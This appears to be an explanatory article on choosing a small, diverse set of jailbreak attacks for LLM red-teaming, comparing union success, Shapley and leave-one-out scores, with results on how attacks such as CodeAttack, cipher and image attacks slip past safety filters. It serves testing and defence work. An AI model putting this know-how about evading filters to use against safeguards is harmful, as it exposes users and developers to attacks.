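# Choosing a Set of Attacks Under a Budget Versus Ranking Attacks One by One

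## The problem of choosing a few attacks from many

An attack on an AI model is a method for getting the model to make a mistake or to do something its developers trained it to refuse. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots, the best-known kind is the jailbreak. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy and glossary from the US standards agency NIST, defines a jailbreak as an attack that a user carries out through prompts to get around restrictions on the model's outputs. Attackers wrap a harmful request in a role-play, encode it in Base64 (a way of representing data as plain text), rephrase it as a question about the past, or append a string of characters that an optimisation program has found to weaken refusals. Each of these methods can turn any harmful request into a prompt that the model is more likely to answer.

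A red team attacks a system on behalf of the people responsible for it, to find flaws before someone else does. It starts with a collection of known attacks, many from published papers. To test an attack on a language model, the team applies it to a list of requests that the model should refuse. A judge, often another language model, labels each answer as a refusal or as compliance. An attack breaks a request when the model complies, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test requests that the attack breaks.

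Large collections of attacks are now easy to build. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes software that turns a jailbreak paper into working attack code in 28 minutes on average. Fang and colleagues ran 30 attacks produced this way on ten models, and the results were very uneven. On GPT-5.1, the strongest attack succeeded on 94 percent of the requests and six attacks succeeded on none. Half of the 30 never worked on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, but one attack, Mousetrap, succeeded on 82 percent of the requests. A tester who ran only a few of the 30 could easily have called that model safe. Fang and colleagues recommend testing defences with "a small but diverse attack set", which leaves open how to choose the attacks.

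The set has to be small because testers must run each attack on each request and have every answer judged. They must repeat this work for each new model and defence, because an attack that succeeds against one may fail against another. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) reports how many tokens (words or pieces of words) this takes with the 30 attacks from Jailbreak Foundry. Its procedure tries the attacks in order of past success and stops when one works or after five attempts. The attacks used about 3,500 tokens per request on GPT-5.2, and about 13,300 when LlamaGuard, a filter that screens requests, was placed in front of the model. Neither figure is large for one request, but the total grows with the number of requests, models and attack settings tested. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested 36 settings of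 a single attack on 100 requests, which required 3,600 responses from each model.

Red teams also pass their attacks to the people who build defences, and each attack takes more resources at that stage. Developers can fine-tune a model to refuse prompts that the attacks produce (adversarial training), or put examples of attacks and refusals in the model's prompt (in-context defence). Each attack they include needs its own examples, and in-context examples take up room in every later conversation.

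### Putting a number on a set

Choosing a set of attacks requires some way of saying that one set is better than another. Write $N$ for the whole collection and $S$ for any selection from it. The utility $v(S)$ is a number that measures how good $S$ is for a stated purpose. The budget $k$ is the number of attacks that the team may choose. The best set is then

$$S_k^\star = \arg\max_{S \subseteq N,\ |S| = k} v(S),$$

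which is to say, among all sets of exactly $k$ attacks, the one with the highest utility. Attacks can also differ in price. Some send one prompt, while others rewrite the prompt after every reply from the model, and in that case it makes more sense to let the budget be a limit on total cost.

The purpose fixes the utility. For a team that wants to find failures, the natural choice is the union success rate, the share of test requests that at least one attack in the set breaks. Let $B$ be the list of test requests, and let $s_a(b)$ be 1 if attack $a$ breaks request $b$ and 0 if it does not. Then

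$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{b \in B} \max_{a \in S} s_a(b).$$

The maximum is 1 if any attack in $S$ works, so further successes on the same request add nothing. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Blind, Not Weak* and credit the practice to AutoAttack, an older test suite for image classifiers. Maple and colleagues call the same quantity Union Coverage. The argument for it is that a real attacker can try several methods on the request they care about.

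The union can be far larger than one would expect from any individual rate. Zhang and colleagues ran eleven attacks on two models that read both images and text, each behind a safety filter. With the best filter, the attacks broke 17 to 20 percent of the requests on average, but 66 percent of the requests on one model and 82 percent on the other were broken by at least one attack. When they strengthened a defence that paraphrases each request several times and takes a vote, the average ASR fell from 23.5 to 22 percent while the union rose from 81 to 83. The rise of two requests in a hundred could well be noise. But eight of the eleven attacks had become weaker, with no measurable drop in the share of requests that an attacker with access to all of them could break.

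Someone who wants to build a safer model needs a different measure. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (Zhou, Lu et al., 2026) proposes valuing attacks by how much safer a model becomes when developers use them to build its defence. To measure this defence utility for a set of attacks $S$, a developer builds a defence from prompts collected from the attacks in $S$, then tests the defended model on jailbreak prompts that were not used to build it. The developer can also test the model on harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. One of the paper's experiments gives a weight of 0.8 to the reduction in attack success and 0.2 to the share of harmless requests that the model does not refuse.

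The second term is needed because a filter that blocks attacks can also refuse many harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues tested five filters on two models under three conditions, and no combination brought union success down to 40 percent while keeping refusals of harmless requests below 70 percent. Ordinary users would see fewer refusals than these results suggest, because the harmless requests came from a benchmark designed to be hard, on which one of the models refused about a quarter even without a filter. The weights are a matter of judgement, and changing them can change which set is best.

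Defence utility also takes far more work to measure than union success rate. A team that has run all its attacks once and recorded which attack broke which request can compute the union success rate of every possible set without querying the model again. These results hold for the model and requests in the record, and may not carry over to the next model. To measure defence utility, the team needs a new defence and a new round of tests for each set, and a collection of 30 attacks contains 142,506 different sets of five.

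### Four attacks and twelve requests

Top-$k$ ranking is a shortcut that scores each attack alone, sorts the scores, and keeps the top $k$. It can choose a poor set, as a small example shows. Suppose a red team has 12 test requests and four attacks. Attacks A and B both break requests 1 to 8, attack C breaks 9, 10 and 11, and attack D breaks only 12. The team can use only two attacks, so it has six pairs to choose from.

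| Pair | Requests broken | Number out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 to 8 | 8 |
| A and C | 1 to 11 | 11 |
| A and D | 1 to 8, and 12 | 9 |
| B and C | 1 to 11 | 11 |
| B and D | 1 to 8, and 12 | 9 |
| C and D | 9 to 12 | 4 |

Top-2 ranking picks A and B because they have the highest success rates, 67 percent each against 25 for C and 8 for D. Together they cover 8 requests. The best pair covers 11, and it combines one of the strong attacks with one that has a low success rate on its own. Ranking even does worse than chance here, since the six possible pairs cover 8.67 requests on average. Only the pair of C and D covers fewer requests than A and B.

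A and B are exact duplicates only to simplify the arithmetic. If B breaks request 9 instead of request 8, A and B together cover 9 requests, slightly more than the random average, which stays at 8.67. A and C still cover 11. So ranking does worse than chance only when the overlap is heavy, but it can miss the best pair with much less overlap.

### Marginal gain, and two shapes of utility

What went wrong in the example is that B's score described B on its own, while the team needed to know what B would add to A. The term for this is marginal gain, the change in utility when one attack joins a given set:

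$$v(a \mid S) = v(S \cup \{a\}) - v(S).$$

The notation follows *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Bilmes, 2022), a tutorial on functions of this kind. B's marginal gain is 8 requests when the set is empty and 0 when A is already in it. C's marginal gain is 3 in both cases. An attack therefore has a marginal gain for each set it could join, and a ranking has to replace all of them with one number.

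In one case that replacement does no harm. A utility is additive (many papers write "modular") if every attack carries a fixed weight $w_a$ and the worth of a set is the sum of its weights:

$$v(S) = \sum_{a \in S} w_a.$$

An attack then adds the same gain to every set, and the $k$ attacks with the largest weights form the best set of size $k$. Conversely, if an attack's gain never depends on which other attacks are in the set, and the empty set is worth zero, then such weights must exist. *Learning with Submodular Functions* (2011) gives this result in slightly different terms. The running example is not additive, since the separate scores of A and B add up to 16 broken requests and there are only 12 requests.

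Union success has a weaker property. A utility is submodular if it has diminishing returns, so that an attack never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) writes the condition as an inequality, which in the present notation reads

$$v(S \cup \{a\}) - v(S) \ \geq\ v(T \cup \{a\}) - v(T) \qquad \text{for } S \subseteq T,\ a \notin T.$$

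Additive utility is the special case in which the two sides of the inequality are always equal. Union success satisfies the inequality for any collection of attacks, because the gain from a new attack is the share of requests that it breaks and the current set misses. As the set grows, it misses the same requests or fewer, so the gain can shrink but cannot rise. Even when utility is submodular, ranking can choose badly, as in the running example, where top-2 ranking picks one of the worst pairs.

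Defence utility has no such guarantee. In Bilmes's breakfast example, coffee and tea are worth less together than the sum of their separate values, because someone who has had one has less need for the other, while milk and coffee are worth more together than apart. Attacks used to build a defence can behave in either way. Zhou and colleagues point out that two attacks that expose the same weakness are redundant, so the second adds little once the first is in the set, while two individually modest attacks may be complementary if they expose different weaknesses. Developers cannot tell which case applies from a table of broken requests, because a model that learns to refuse attack A may or may not also refuse attack C.

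### Credit and choice

Attribution and subset selection are different problems, though they are easily confused. Attribution gives each attack a number for how much credit it deserves for what the collection achieves. Subset selection chooses which $k$ attacks to use, and its answer is the set $S_k^\star$ defined above. That set need not consist of the attacks with the highest attribution numbers, and Zhou and colleagues, who study both problems, write that "These tasks are not equivalent".

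Attribution can help a company divide payments among outside researchers who find new attacks, or help a defender decide what to study next by showing which kinds of attack contribute most. Attribution scores include the leave-one-out value, which is the utility lost when one attack is removed from the full collection, and the Shapley value, which is an attack's marginal gain averaged over every order in which the attacks could be added. Problems arise when someone uses these scores to choose a set by taking the highest-ranked attacks.

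In the running example, even a fair division of credit leads to the wrong pair. A and B succeed on the same requests, 1 to 8, so an even split credits each of them with four requests, C with three and D with one. A and B are still the top two. The split lowers both their scores because they overlap, but the team needs one of them at full value and has no use for the other. No score that treats identical attacks alike can give one full value and the other none.

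Choosing training data for machine learning is formally the same problem, in which every subset has a utility and the goal is to find the best subset of size $k$. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes selecting from credits, by taking the data points with the highest Shapley values, as common practice in that field. The published results it collects are mixed, since some studies found that this practice clearly beat a random choice and others found it no better than random.

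## How single attacks are scored

To rank attacks, a red team needs a score for each one. Scores differ mainly in which other attacks are already in the set when the team calculates what a new attack adds. They also differ in how many times the team must measure the utility $v$, which matters a great deal when each measurement requires building and testing a new defence.

### Attack success rate

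The most common score ignores the other attacks altogether. In the notation used above for union success,

$$\mathrm{ASR}(a) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B} s_a(b),$$

the share of the requests in $B$ that attack $a$ breaks. It takes no measurement of $v$, because the team only has to run each attack against an undefended model.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that ASR also depends on the list of requests, the judge, and the rule for counting repeated tries. The counting rule alone can have a larger effect than everything else. Suppose each try of an attack has a 10 percent chance of success on any request. Its ASR is 10 percent if testers allow one try per request. If they allow 50 independent tries and count a request as broken when any of them works, its ASR is 99.5 percent. A ranking compiled from published rates may therefore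 sort attacks by how many tries the testers allowed.

Chouldechova and colleagues accept a comparison of two attacks' success rates only if the rates estimate quantities that can sensibly be compared and each rate validly measures its quantity. A team that runs every attack itself, with the same requests, judge and number of tries, avoids most problems with these conditions. But a judge that cannot read Base64 will still score an attack too low if it makes the model answer in Base64.

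### Adding to nothing, removing from everything

The singleton gain is the marginal gain of an attack when the set is empty:

$$v(\{a\}) - v(\varnothing).$$

Scoring $n$ attacks this way takes $n+1$ measurements, one for each attack and one for the empty set. If the utility is union success, the singleton gain is the attack's ASR. If it is defence utility, the singleton gain measures how much safer a model becomes when developers build its defence from that attack alone. The two scores can rank attacks differently, because an attack that seldom works may still supply examples that teach a model to refuse other attacks. Zhou and colleagues found only a weak relation between the two rankings on the model they tested.

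The leave-one-out value comes from the other end, where every other attack is already present:

$$v(N) - v(N\setminus\{a\}).$$

Leave-one-out scoring also takes $n+1$ measurements. In the running example, where A and B break the same requests, the singleton gains are 8, 8, 3 and 1 requests. The leave-one-out values are 0, 0, 3 and 1, because removing either A or B loses nothing while the other remains.

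Ranking by ASR or singleton gain therefore picks A and B, while ranking by leave-one-out picks C and D, the worst of the six pairs. The leave-one-out values are correct, since the team could drop either A or B without loss. But it could not drop both without loss, and a list of individual values cannot show that.

### Solver portfolios and the Shapley value

Researchers who build SAT solvers encountered both faults long before anyone ranked jailbreaks. A SAT solver is a program that tries to make a logical formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. No solver is best on every formula, so researchers combine several into a portfolio. At best, a portfolio solves every formula that at least one of its members can solve. This is the same measure as union success, with solvers in place of attacks and formulas in place of requests.

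*Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios* (Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2016) examines two ways of scoring the solvers in a portfolio. The first is standalone performance, which corresponds to the singleton gain. It ranks two strong solvers near the top even if they are almost identical, and it ranks a solver low if it is weak overall but handles a few problems the others cannot solve. Earlier researchers had therefore suggested the second, a solver's marginal contribution to the full portfolio, which is the leave-one-out value. However, this score drops to almost nothing for an essential solver when someone adds a copy of it.

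Fréchette and colleagues proposed the Shapley value instead, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide what a group achieves among its members. As a formula, the average of an attack's marginal gains over all joining orders is

$$\phi_a = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_a^{\pi}\cup\{a\}) - v(P_a^{\pi})\right].$$

Here $\pi$ runs over the $n!$ orders, and $P_a^{\pi}$ is the set of attacks that come before $a$ in order $\pi$. Fréchette and colleagues point out that using the standalone score is equivalent to assuming that the member always joins first, and using the leave-one-out value is equivalent to assuming that it always joins last. They also give an equivalent method, which is to average the member's gain over all the sets of each size that it could join, then average the results across sizes. The calculation for attack A in the running example is as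 follows.

| Attacks already present | Possible sets | A's average gain, in requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the empty set | 8 |
| 1 | B; C; D | (0 + 8 + 8) / 3 = 5.33 |
| 2 | B and C; B and D; C and D | (0 + 0 + 8) / 3 = 2.67 |
| 3 | B, C and D | 0 |

A's Shapley value is 4, the mean of the last column. The top row gives A's singleton gain, and the bottom row gives its leave-one-out value.

The calculation uses the utility of every possible set of attacks, so an exact answer for $n$ attacks takes $2^n$ measurements. With 10 attacks there are 1,024 defences to measure, and with 30 there are more than a billion. In practice, developers estimate the values from a sample of orderings or with a surrogate model.

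### Splitting each broken request

For union success, the team can get exact Shapley values by simple counting. Take one request that $m$ attacks break. In any joining order, whichever of the $m$ arrives first gains the request, and the others gain nothing from it. Each of them arrives first in the same share of orders, so each earns $1/m$ on average. Union success adds up the requests, and the Shapley value of a sum is the sum of the Shapley values. Each broken request is therefore worth 1, split equally among the attacks that break it. Writing $m_b$ for the number of attacks in the collection that break request $b$,

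$$\phi_a = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\,:\,s_a(b)=1}\frac{1}{m_b}.$$

The even split of credit in the running example, 4, 4, 3 and 1, was thus the Shapley value all along.

*Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for payments to news publishers. If several publishers have reported a fact that an AI system uses in an answer, splitting the payment for that fact equally among them gives each its Shapley value. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) extends the argument to graded scores, which is useful when a judge rates answers from 0 to 1 and the utility counts the highest rating. Suppose three attacks score 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 on a request. All three share the first 0.2 equally, the two stronger attacks share the next 0.3 equally, and the strongest gets the last 0.5. Their Shapley values are about 0.07, 0.22 and 0.72.

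The table sets the scores side by side, again in requests.

| Score | Measurements of $v$ | A | B | C | D | Top two | Requests broken by the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 0 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 1 | A and B | 8 |
| Singleton gain | $n+1$ | 8 | 8 | 3 | 1 | A and B | 8 |
| Leave-one-out | $n+1$ | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | C and D | 4 |
| Shapley value | $2^n$ | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | A and B | 8 |

The measurement counts come from Zhou and colleagues. They matter for defence utility but not for union success, which requires only one record of the attacks' results.

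Under diminishing returns, an attack's Shapley value lies between its leave-one-out value and its singleton gain. *Compensation Design* (2026) proves that it is never below the leave-one-out value, because an attack adds least when all the others are already present. It is also never above the singleton gain, because an attack adds most when no others are present. For complementary attacks, the order can reverse. If two attacks are worth 1 together and 0 separately, each has a singleton gain of 0, a Shapley value of one half and a leave-one-out value of 1.

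### What the SAT competitions showed

Fréchette and colleagues computed all three scores for solvers in four SAT competitions between 2009 and 2014. On each problem, they gave a portfolio the best score that any of its members achieved. A solver scored 1 for solving the problem, plus a speed bonus too small to outweigh solving one more problem. The largest portfolio had 33 solvers, which form more than 8.5 billion possible subsets. Their program still found the exact Shapley values in 14 seconds on a three-year-old laptop, because the score depends only on the best member for each problem.

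In the 2014 track for hand-made problems, glueSplit_clasp solved the most, 208 out of 300. SparrowToRiss solved 206, but at least one other solver could also solve each of those, so its leave-one-out value was practically zero. It still had the highest Shapley value, 12.5 against 11.9 for glueSplit_clasp, because it solved many problems that most other solvers could not.

Two solvers in the same track, Riss and Riss.1, were a real case of A and B. Each solved 172 problems and had a leave-one-out value of zero and a Shapley value of 6.9. Fréchette and colleagues conclude that a portfolio should include at least one of them. That is sensible advice, but it comes from looking at the scores together, since a ranking places the two solvers side by side and doesn't show that one may be enough.

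The largest change of rank came in 2013, among problems from practical applications. The solver minipure solved 156 problems, third from last among 28 entrants, but had the second-highest Shapley value, 17.5. Glucose solved 201 problems and had a value of 9.5. Only one of the problems minipure solved was solved by no other solver, so most of its credit came from problems that few others could solve.

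In the 2014 track for random problems, the Shapley value ranked the ten solvers in the same order as standalone performance did, but it widened the winner's lead. The winner, dimetheus, solved 115 problems and the runner-up solved 101, while their Shapley values were 32.5 and 18.1, partly because dimetheus solved 16 problems that no other solver could.

These results show that the Shapley value brings out strengths that the other two scores hide, but Fréchette and colleagues did not test whether the solvers with the highest Shapley values make the best portfolio. They write that the value can help in deciding which solvers to include but "does not constitute an automatic technique for doing so". One reason they give is that a working portfolio relies on a model to pick a solver for each problem, and that model may fail to exploit a solver's strengths.

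*Quantifying Algorithmic Improvements over Time*, by Kotthoff, Fréchette and colleagues, gives a small example in which ranking by Shapley value identifies the best pair of solvers. There are three problems. Solver 1 solves the first two, solver 2 only the first, solver 3 only the second, and solver 4 only the third. The standalone scores are 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the leave-one-out values are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so both rankings have a three-way tie for second place. The Shapley values are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which puts solvers 1 and 4 at the top, and they are the only pair that solves all three problems. Solvers 2 and 3 overlap with solver 1 but are weaker than it, so sharing credit lowers their rank. In the running example, the two overlapping attacks are equally strong, and both stay at the top.

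### Semivalues

The Shapley value gives the same weight to each size of set that an attack might join. Other weights give other scores, and the whole family goes by the name of semivalues. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making*, write them as

$$\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{a\}} \alpha_{|S|}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{a\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

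where the weight $\alpha_{|S|}$ depends only on the size of $S$, and the weights of all the sets add up to 1. Putting all the weight on the empty set gives the singleton gain, and putting it all on the largest set gives the leave-one-out value.

The best-known alternative to Shapley is the Banzhaf value, which weights every set equally, at $1/2^{n-1}$. It is an attack's expected gain when a fair coin toss decides whether each of the other attacks is present. For union success, an attack scores $1/2^{m-1}$ on a request that $m$ attacks break, because it adds something only when the other $m-1$ are all absent. If two attacks break a request, each scores one half, as under Shapley, so the running example again yields 4, 4, 3 and 1 and the same poor choice of A and B. If three attacks break it, each scores a quarter instead of a third.

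The argument for the Banzhaf value is that it tolerates noise. Defence utility is noisy because two training runs on the same attacks can produce models that differ in safety. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) proves that, of all semivalues, the Banzhaf value tolerates the largest measurement errors before two items swap places in the ranking. It weights all measurements equally, which limits the effect of an error in any one of them. This makes the ranking more reproducible, but if the ranking would pick a poor set even without noise, greater reproducibility only makes it pick that set more consistently.

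Chi and colleagues also show that fitting an additive formula to the utilities of all possible sets by ordinary least squares gives the Banzhaf values as weights. Shapley values come from a similar fit that weights the sets differently and requires the formula to give the correct utility for the full set. In the running example, the least-squares formula starts at 2 requests and adds 4 for A, 4 for B, 3 for C and 1 for D. It predicts 10 broken requests for A and B and 9 for A and C, but the pairs actually break 8 and 11, so even the best additive fit puts them in the wrong order.

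### What a fair division is good for

The main argument for the Shapley value is that it divides credit fairly, in a precise sense. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) states Shapley's theorem that only one way of scoring has all four of these properties:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the utility of the full collection (counting the empty set as zero).
- Symmetry: two attacks that would add the same amount to every set get the same score.
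- Null player: an attack that never adds anything gets zero.
- Additivity: if the utility is the sum of two utilities, each attack's score is the sum of its scores under the two. (Some authors state a slightly stronger version called linearity.)

These properties suit a payment scheme. A company that used them to divide a fixed sum among the researchers who found its attacks would pay out exactly that sum, pay nothing for useless attacks, and pay equally for equally useful ones. It could also score two lists of requests separately and add the results. Leave-one-out has every property except efficiency. In the running example, it would pay for only 4 of the 12 broken requests, and the researchers who found A and B would receive nothing for the other 8. *Data Shapley* (2019) rejected leave-one-out as an inequitable way to value training data and proposed the Shapley value instead.

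An attack's Shapley value depends on which other attacks are in the collection. If B were missing, A's value would be 8 instead of 4. Mobius and colleagues found a large effect of this kind when they traced the facts in AI answers to 1,974 search queries about a heavily covered news story. When they counted only the articles retrieved for each answer, 86 percent of the facts and comments cited each seemed to come from a single publisher, but only 27 percent did in an index of the whole news collection. A red team with a small collection can likewise mistake a common attack for a unique one, and its scores will change as the collection grows.

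The Shapley value also rewards copying. If the researcher behind A submits a copy of it, three attacks share requests 1 to 8, and the researcher gets two thirds of the credit, 5.33 requests instead of 4. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (Zheng, Chang and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for training data, where someone who merely duplicates a whole dataset receives half its value. The Banzhaf value removes this incentive. A and one copy would get 2 requests each, the same total as A alone, and A and two copies would get only 3 in all. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proposes a modified Shapley value with the same protection.

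The scores can also help a defender see why an attack matters. For union success, an attack's Shapley value divided by its singleton gain is the average share of credit it receives for each request it breaks. A receives half the credit on average, while C receives all of it because no other attack breaks the same requests. A defender might study C first, despite its low ASR, because no other attack in the collection exposes the same weakness.

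Symmetry causes a problem for selection because it gives A and B equal scores. A ranking that is right for a budget of one must put A or B first, and the equal scores then put the other second, where C should be. Changing the weights of a semivalue cannot make the ranking right for budgets of both one and two. Weights that favour larger sets can lower A and B to 2 each, which makes the top two C and one of the pair, the best choice for a budget of two. But the same ranking picks C when the team can run only one attack, and C breaks 3 requests while A breaks 8.

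*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes symmetry for methods that return a set instead of a list of scores. If two items are interchangeable and the best set contains only one of them, swapping in the other gives an equally good set. This treats the two items alike without requiring the team to choose both.

Another option is to give up symmetry. Zheng and colleagues average only over orders in which original data come before their copies. If B is treated as a copy of A, the scores become 8, 0, 3 and 1, and the top two are A and C, which is the best pair. But someone has to supply the order, and an order that works for assigning credit may not work for choosing a set. Kotthoff and colleagues order solvers by date, so the first solver to solve a problem gets the credit. In their example, if solvers 2 and 3 appeared in 2015, solver 1 in 2016 and solver 4 in 2017, then solver 1 scores 0 and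 the others score 1 each. Solver 1 comes last even though it belongs to the only pair that solves all three problems.

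## How attacks overlap, complete or hinder one another

In the running example, attacks A and B each break eight requests, and they still break only eight when a team uses both. This is a fact about the pair, so it takes a measure defined on pairs to express it. For attacks $a$ and $b$ and a set $S$ that contains neither, the pairwise interaction is

$$I(a,b \mid S) = v(S\cup\{a,b\}) - v(S\cup\{a\}) - v(S\cup\{b\}) + v(S).$$

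The interaction between attacks $a$ and $b$ is $b$'s marginal gain when $a$ is in the set, minus its marginal gain when $a$ is absent. If the interaction is negative, the attacks are redundant, because having one lowers what the other adds. If it is positive, they are complementary. With no other attacks in the set, the interaction is 8 − 8 − 8 + 0 = −8 requests for A and B, and 11 − 8 − 3 + 0 = 0 for A and C.

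For union success, the interaction equals minus the share of requests that both attacks break and $S$ misses, so it can be zero but never positive. Zhang et al. and Maple et al. use "complementary" more loosely, for attacks that break different requests. A and C are complementary in that sense, although their combined gain equals the sum of their separate gains.

Individual success rates are a poor guide to how much two attacks overlap. When Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads text and images, an attack called CodeAttack, which presents the request as a programming task, broke 59 of 100 requests. Another attack, which rewrites the request as set theory, broke 47. Both must have broken at least 6 of the same requests, since 59 and 47 add up to 106, but they could have all 47 in common. Based on the rates alone, the two attacks together could break anywhere from 59 to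 all 100 requests.

Interactions also change as the set grows. Suppose the collection held a copy of A, so that A, B and the copy each broke requests 1 to 8. Their singleton gains add up to 24 and their three pairwise interactions to −24, for a total of zero, but together they break 8 requests. Once A is in the set, the interaction between B and the copy is zero because neither can add anything. A team therefore needs to know how two attacks interact given the attacks it has already chosen, which a table of pairs measured in isolation doesn't show.

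### Gains and losses in a defence

When attacks are used to build a defence, they can interact positively, with one adding more alongside another than it would on its own. Adding an attack can also lower the utility of the whole set, which never happens when utility is measured by union success. This negative marginal gain is called interference. Redundancy is milder, since the second attack adds less than it would on its own but may still add something.

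An invented case shows all three effects. Using the weights from one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, a developer scores each defence as 0.8 times the fall in attack success, in percentage points, plus 0.2 times the percentage of harmless requests the model answers. An undefended model that answers every harmless request scores 20. A defence built from attack E cuts attack success by 40 points and causes no extra refusals, so it scores 52. The developer can add attack F, G or H.

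| Attack | Score alone | Score with E | Gain alone | Gain when added to E | Interaction with E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 52 | 56 | 32 | 4 | −28 |
| G | 28 | 76 | 8 | 24 | +16 |
| H | 26 | 48 | 6 | −4 | −10 |

Alone, F is as good as E, but it exposes nearly the same weakness, and together they cut attack success by only 45 points. G alone cuts attack success by 10 points, yet E and G together cut it by 70. This could happen if many of the test prompts combine both tricks and the model has to recognise both before it refuses. E and H together cut attack success by 45 points, slightly more than E alone, but the model then answers only 60 percent of harmless requests. H would improve the defence for a developer who cared only about attack success, but it interferes here because this developer also cares about harmless requests.

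Zhang and colleagues stacked layers of defence, and some of the layers interfered with each other. They added a step in which the model transcribes any text in an image and restates the request in plain words, so that a safety filter can judge the restatement. With LlamaGuard-3 as the filter, this step raised the attacks' union success from 66 to 78 percent. LlamaGuard-3 blocked 94 percent of the original CodeAttack prompts but only 21 percent after restatement, because the restatement described a harmless programming task and left out the request hidden inside it.

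With another filter, WildGuard, the same step lowered union success from 77 to 68 percent but raised refusals of harmless requests from 48 to 62 percent. This is a net gain of about 4.4 points if union success has a weight of 0.8 and refusals 0.2, but a net loss of about 2.5 points if the weights are equal. Whether an addition interferes can therefore depend on how much the developer minds extra refusals.

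There is also weak evidence that the defences complement each other. The attacks succeeded on 89 percent of requests with no defence, 43 percent with the best combination of filter and extra steps, and 81 percent with the defence based on paraphrasing and voting. With all of these defences stacked together, the attacks succeeded on 30 percent. The joint reduction is 59 points and the separate reductions add up to 54, so the interaction is +5. The positive sign could easily be noise, because results moved by up to 10 points when Zhang and colleagues repeated the tests.

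### Eleven encoded jailbreaks

The most detailed measurements of overlap between jailbreaks come from the same study. Five of its eleven attacks rewrite a request as another kind of text, such as formal logic or classical Chinese, and the other six put it into an image. Zhang and colleagues ran each attack on 100 requests from HarmBench, a public list of harmful requests. For Qwen2.5-VL, they then worked out how much each attack contributed to the union with no defence, with each of five filters, and with each filter plus the restating step.

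| Defence | Union success (%) | Best single attack (%) | Its share of the union | Union divided by mean ASR | Attacks the union cannot lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 59 | 66% | 3.3 | 3 |
| Filter alone | 66–84 | 36–61 | 53–73% | 3.9–4.7 | 4–6 |
| Filter and restating step | 68–81 | 46–52 | 63–71% | 4.7–6.8 | 4–6 |

The best single attack always missed at least 20 of the 100 requests that some other attack could break, and in one condition it missed 37. The last column counts the attacks with a positive leave-one-out value, meaning that removing any one of them would shrink the union. A team needs at least that many attacks to keep the full union. It may need more, because it may be able to drop either of two attacks but not both, as with A and B. Against a filtered model, the minimum was four to six of the eleven attacks.

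Two attacks accounted for most of the requests that only one attack could break. With the restating step in place, 18 to 27 of the 100 requests, depending on the filter, broke only under CodeAttack. Another 6 to 13 broke only under an attack that scatters the request among harmless items in an image. No other attack had more than 6 such requests.

The ratio of union to mean equals the number of attacks divided by the average number of attacks that break each broken request. With no defence, the ratio was 3.3, so each broken request fell to an average of about 3.3 of the 11 attacks. In the most extreme condition, where the ratio was 6.8, the average was only 1.6. The stronger defence had removed much of the overlap along with many of the successes, so the mean success rate understated the union by a larger factor. But adding an attack that never works easily inflates the ratio, because it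 lowers the mean without changing the union. One of the eleven, the Base64 attack, broke at most one request in any of these conditions.

A union can be large even when the attacks overlap more than chance would predict. If each attack's successes had fallen on the requests at random, independently of the others, the eleven success rates with no defence would have produced a union of about 97 percent, but the actual union was 89 percent. With WildGuard and the restating step, the same calculation gives 76 percent, compared with an actual 68 percent. The extra overlap is probably due to some requests being easier to break by any method. The union was still far above the success rate of the best single attack because the attacks missed different requests.

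Zhang and colleagues chose the attacks so that no single restating step would deal with all of them, and attacks chosen without that aim might overlap more. The classical Chinese attack was also weaker than it should have been, because the language model that translated the requests refused 26 of the 100, and these had to be counted as failures. Leaving that attack out changed the unions by 0 to 6 points.

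Whether the restating step appeared to work also depended on which attacks were included. Zhang and colleagues tested the step across five filters and two models. When they used all eleven attacks, it did not lower union success by a statistically significant amount in any of the ten combinations, but when they left out CodeAttack, it did in nine.

### Different settings of the same attack

Overlap also matters within a single attack, since most attacks have settings that a tester must choose. Maple and colleagues studied two such attacks, PAIR and bijection learning, again with 100 HarmBench requests. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites the request over several rounds. They combined each of its three standard instruction templates with one, two or three rounds, for nine settings. In bijection learning, the prompt contains examples that teach the model a cipher, followed by the request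 written in that cipher. They varied how many letters the cipher changes and how many examples the prompt contains, for 36 settings.

| Attack | Model | Mean ASR (%) | Best setting (%) | Union of settings (%) | Gap between best and union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Mistral-7B | 39.7 | 69 | 88 | 19 |
| PAIR | Qwen3-0.6B | 51.6 | 75 | 93 | 18 |
| Bijection learning | Mistral-7B | 15.9 | 81 | 100 | 19 |
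| Bijection learning | Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1 | 52 | 85 | 33 |
| Bijection learning | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7 | 17 | 43 | 26 |

Maple and colleagues conclude that different settings of an attack succeed on different requests, and that a defender who looks only at the best setting will underestimate the danger. The second conclusion is hard to dispute, since on Llama-3.1-8B the best setting of bijection learning broke one request in six, while the 36 settings together broke 43 percent.

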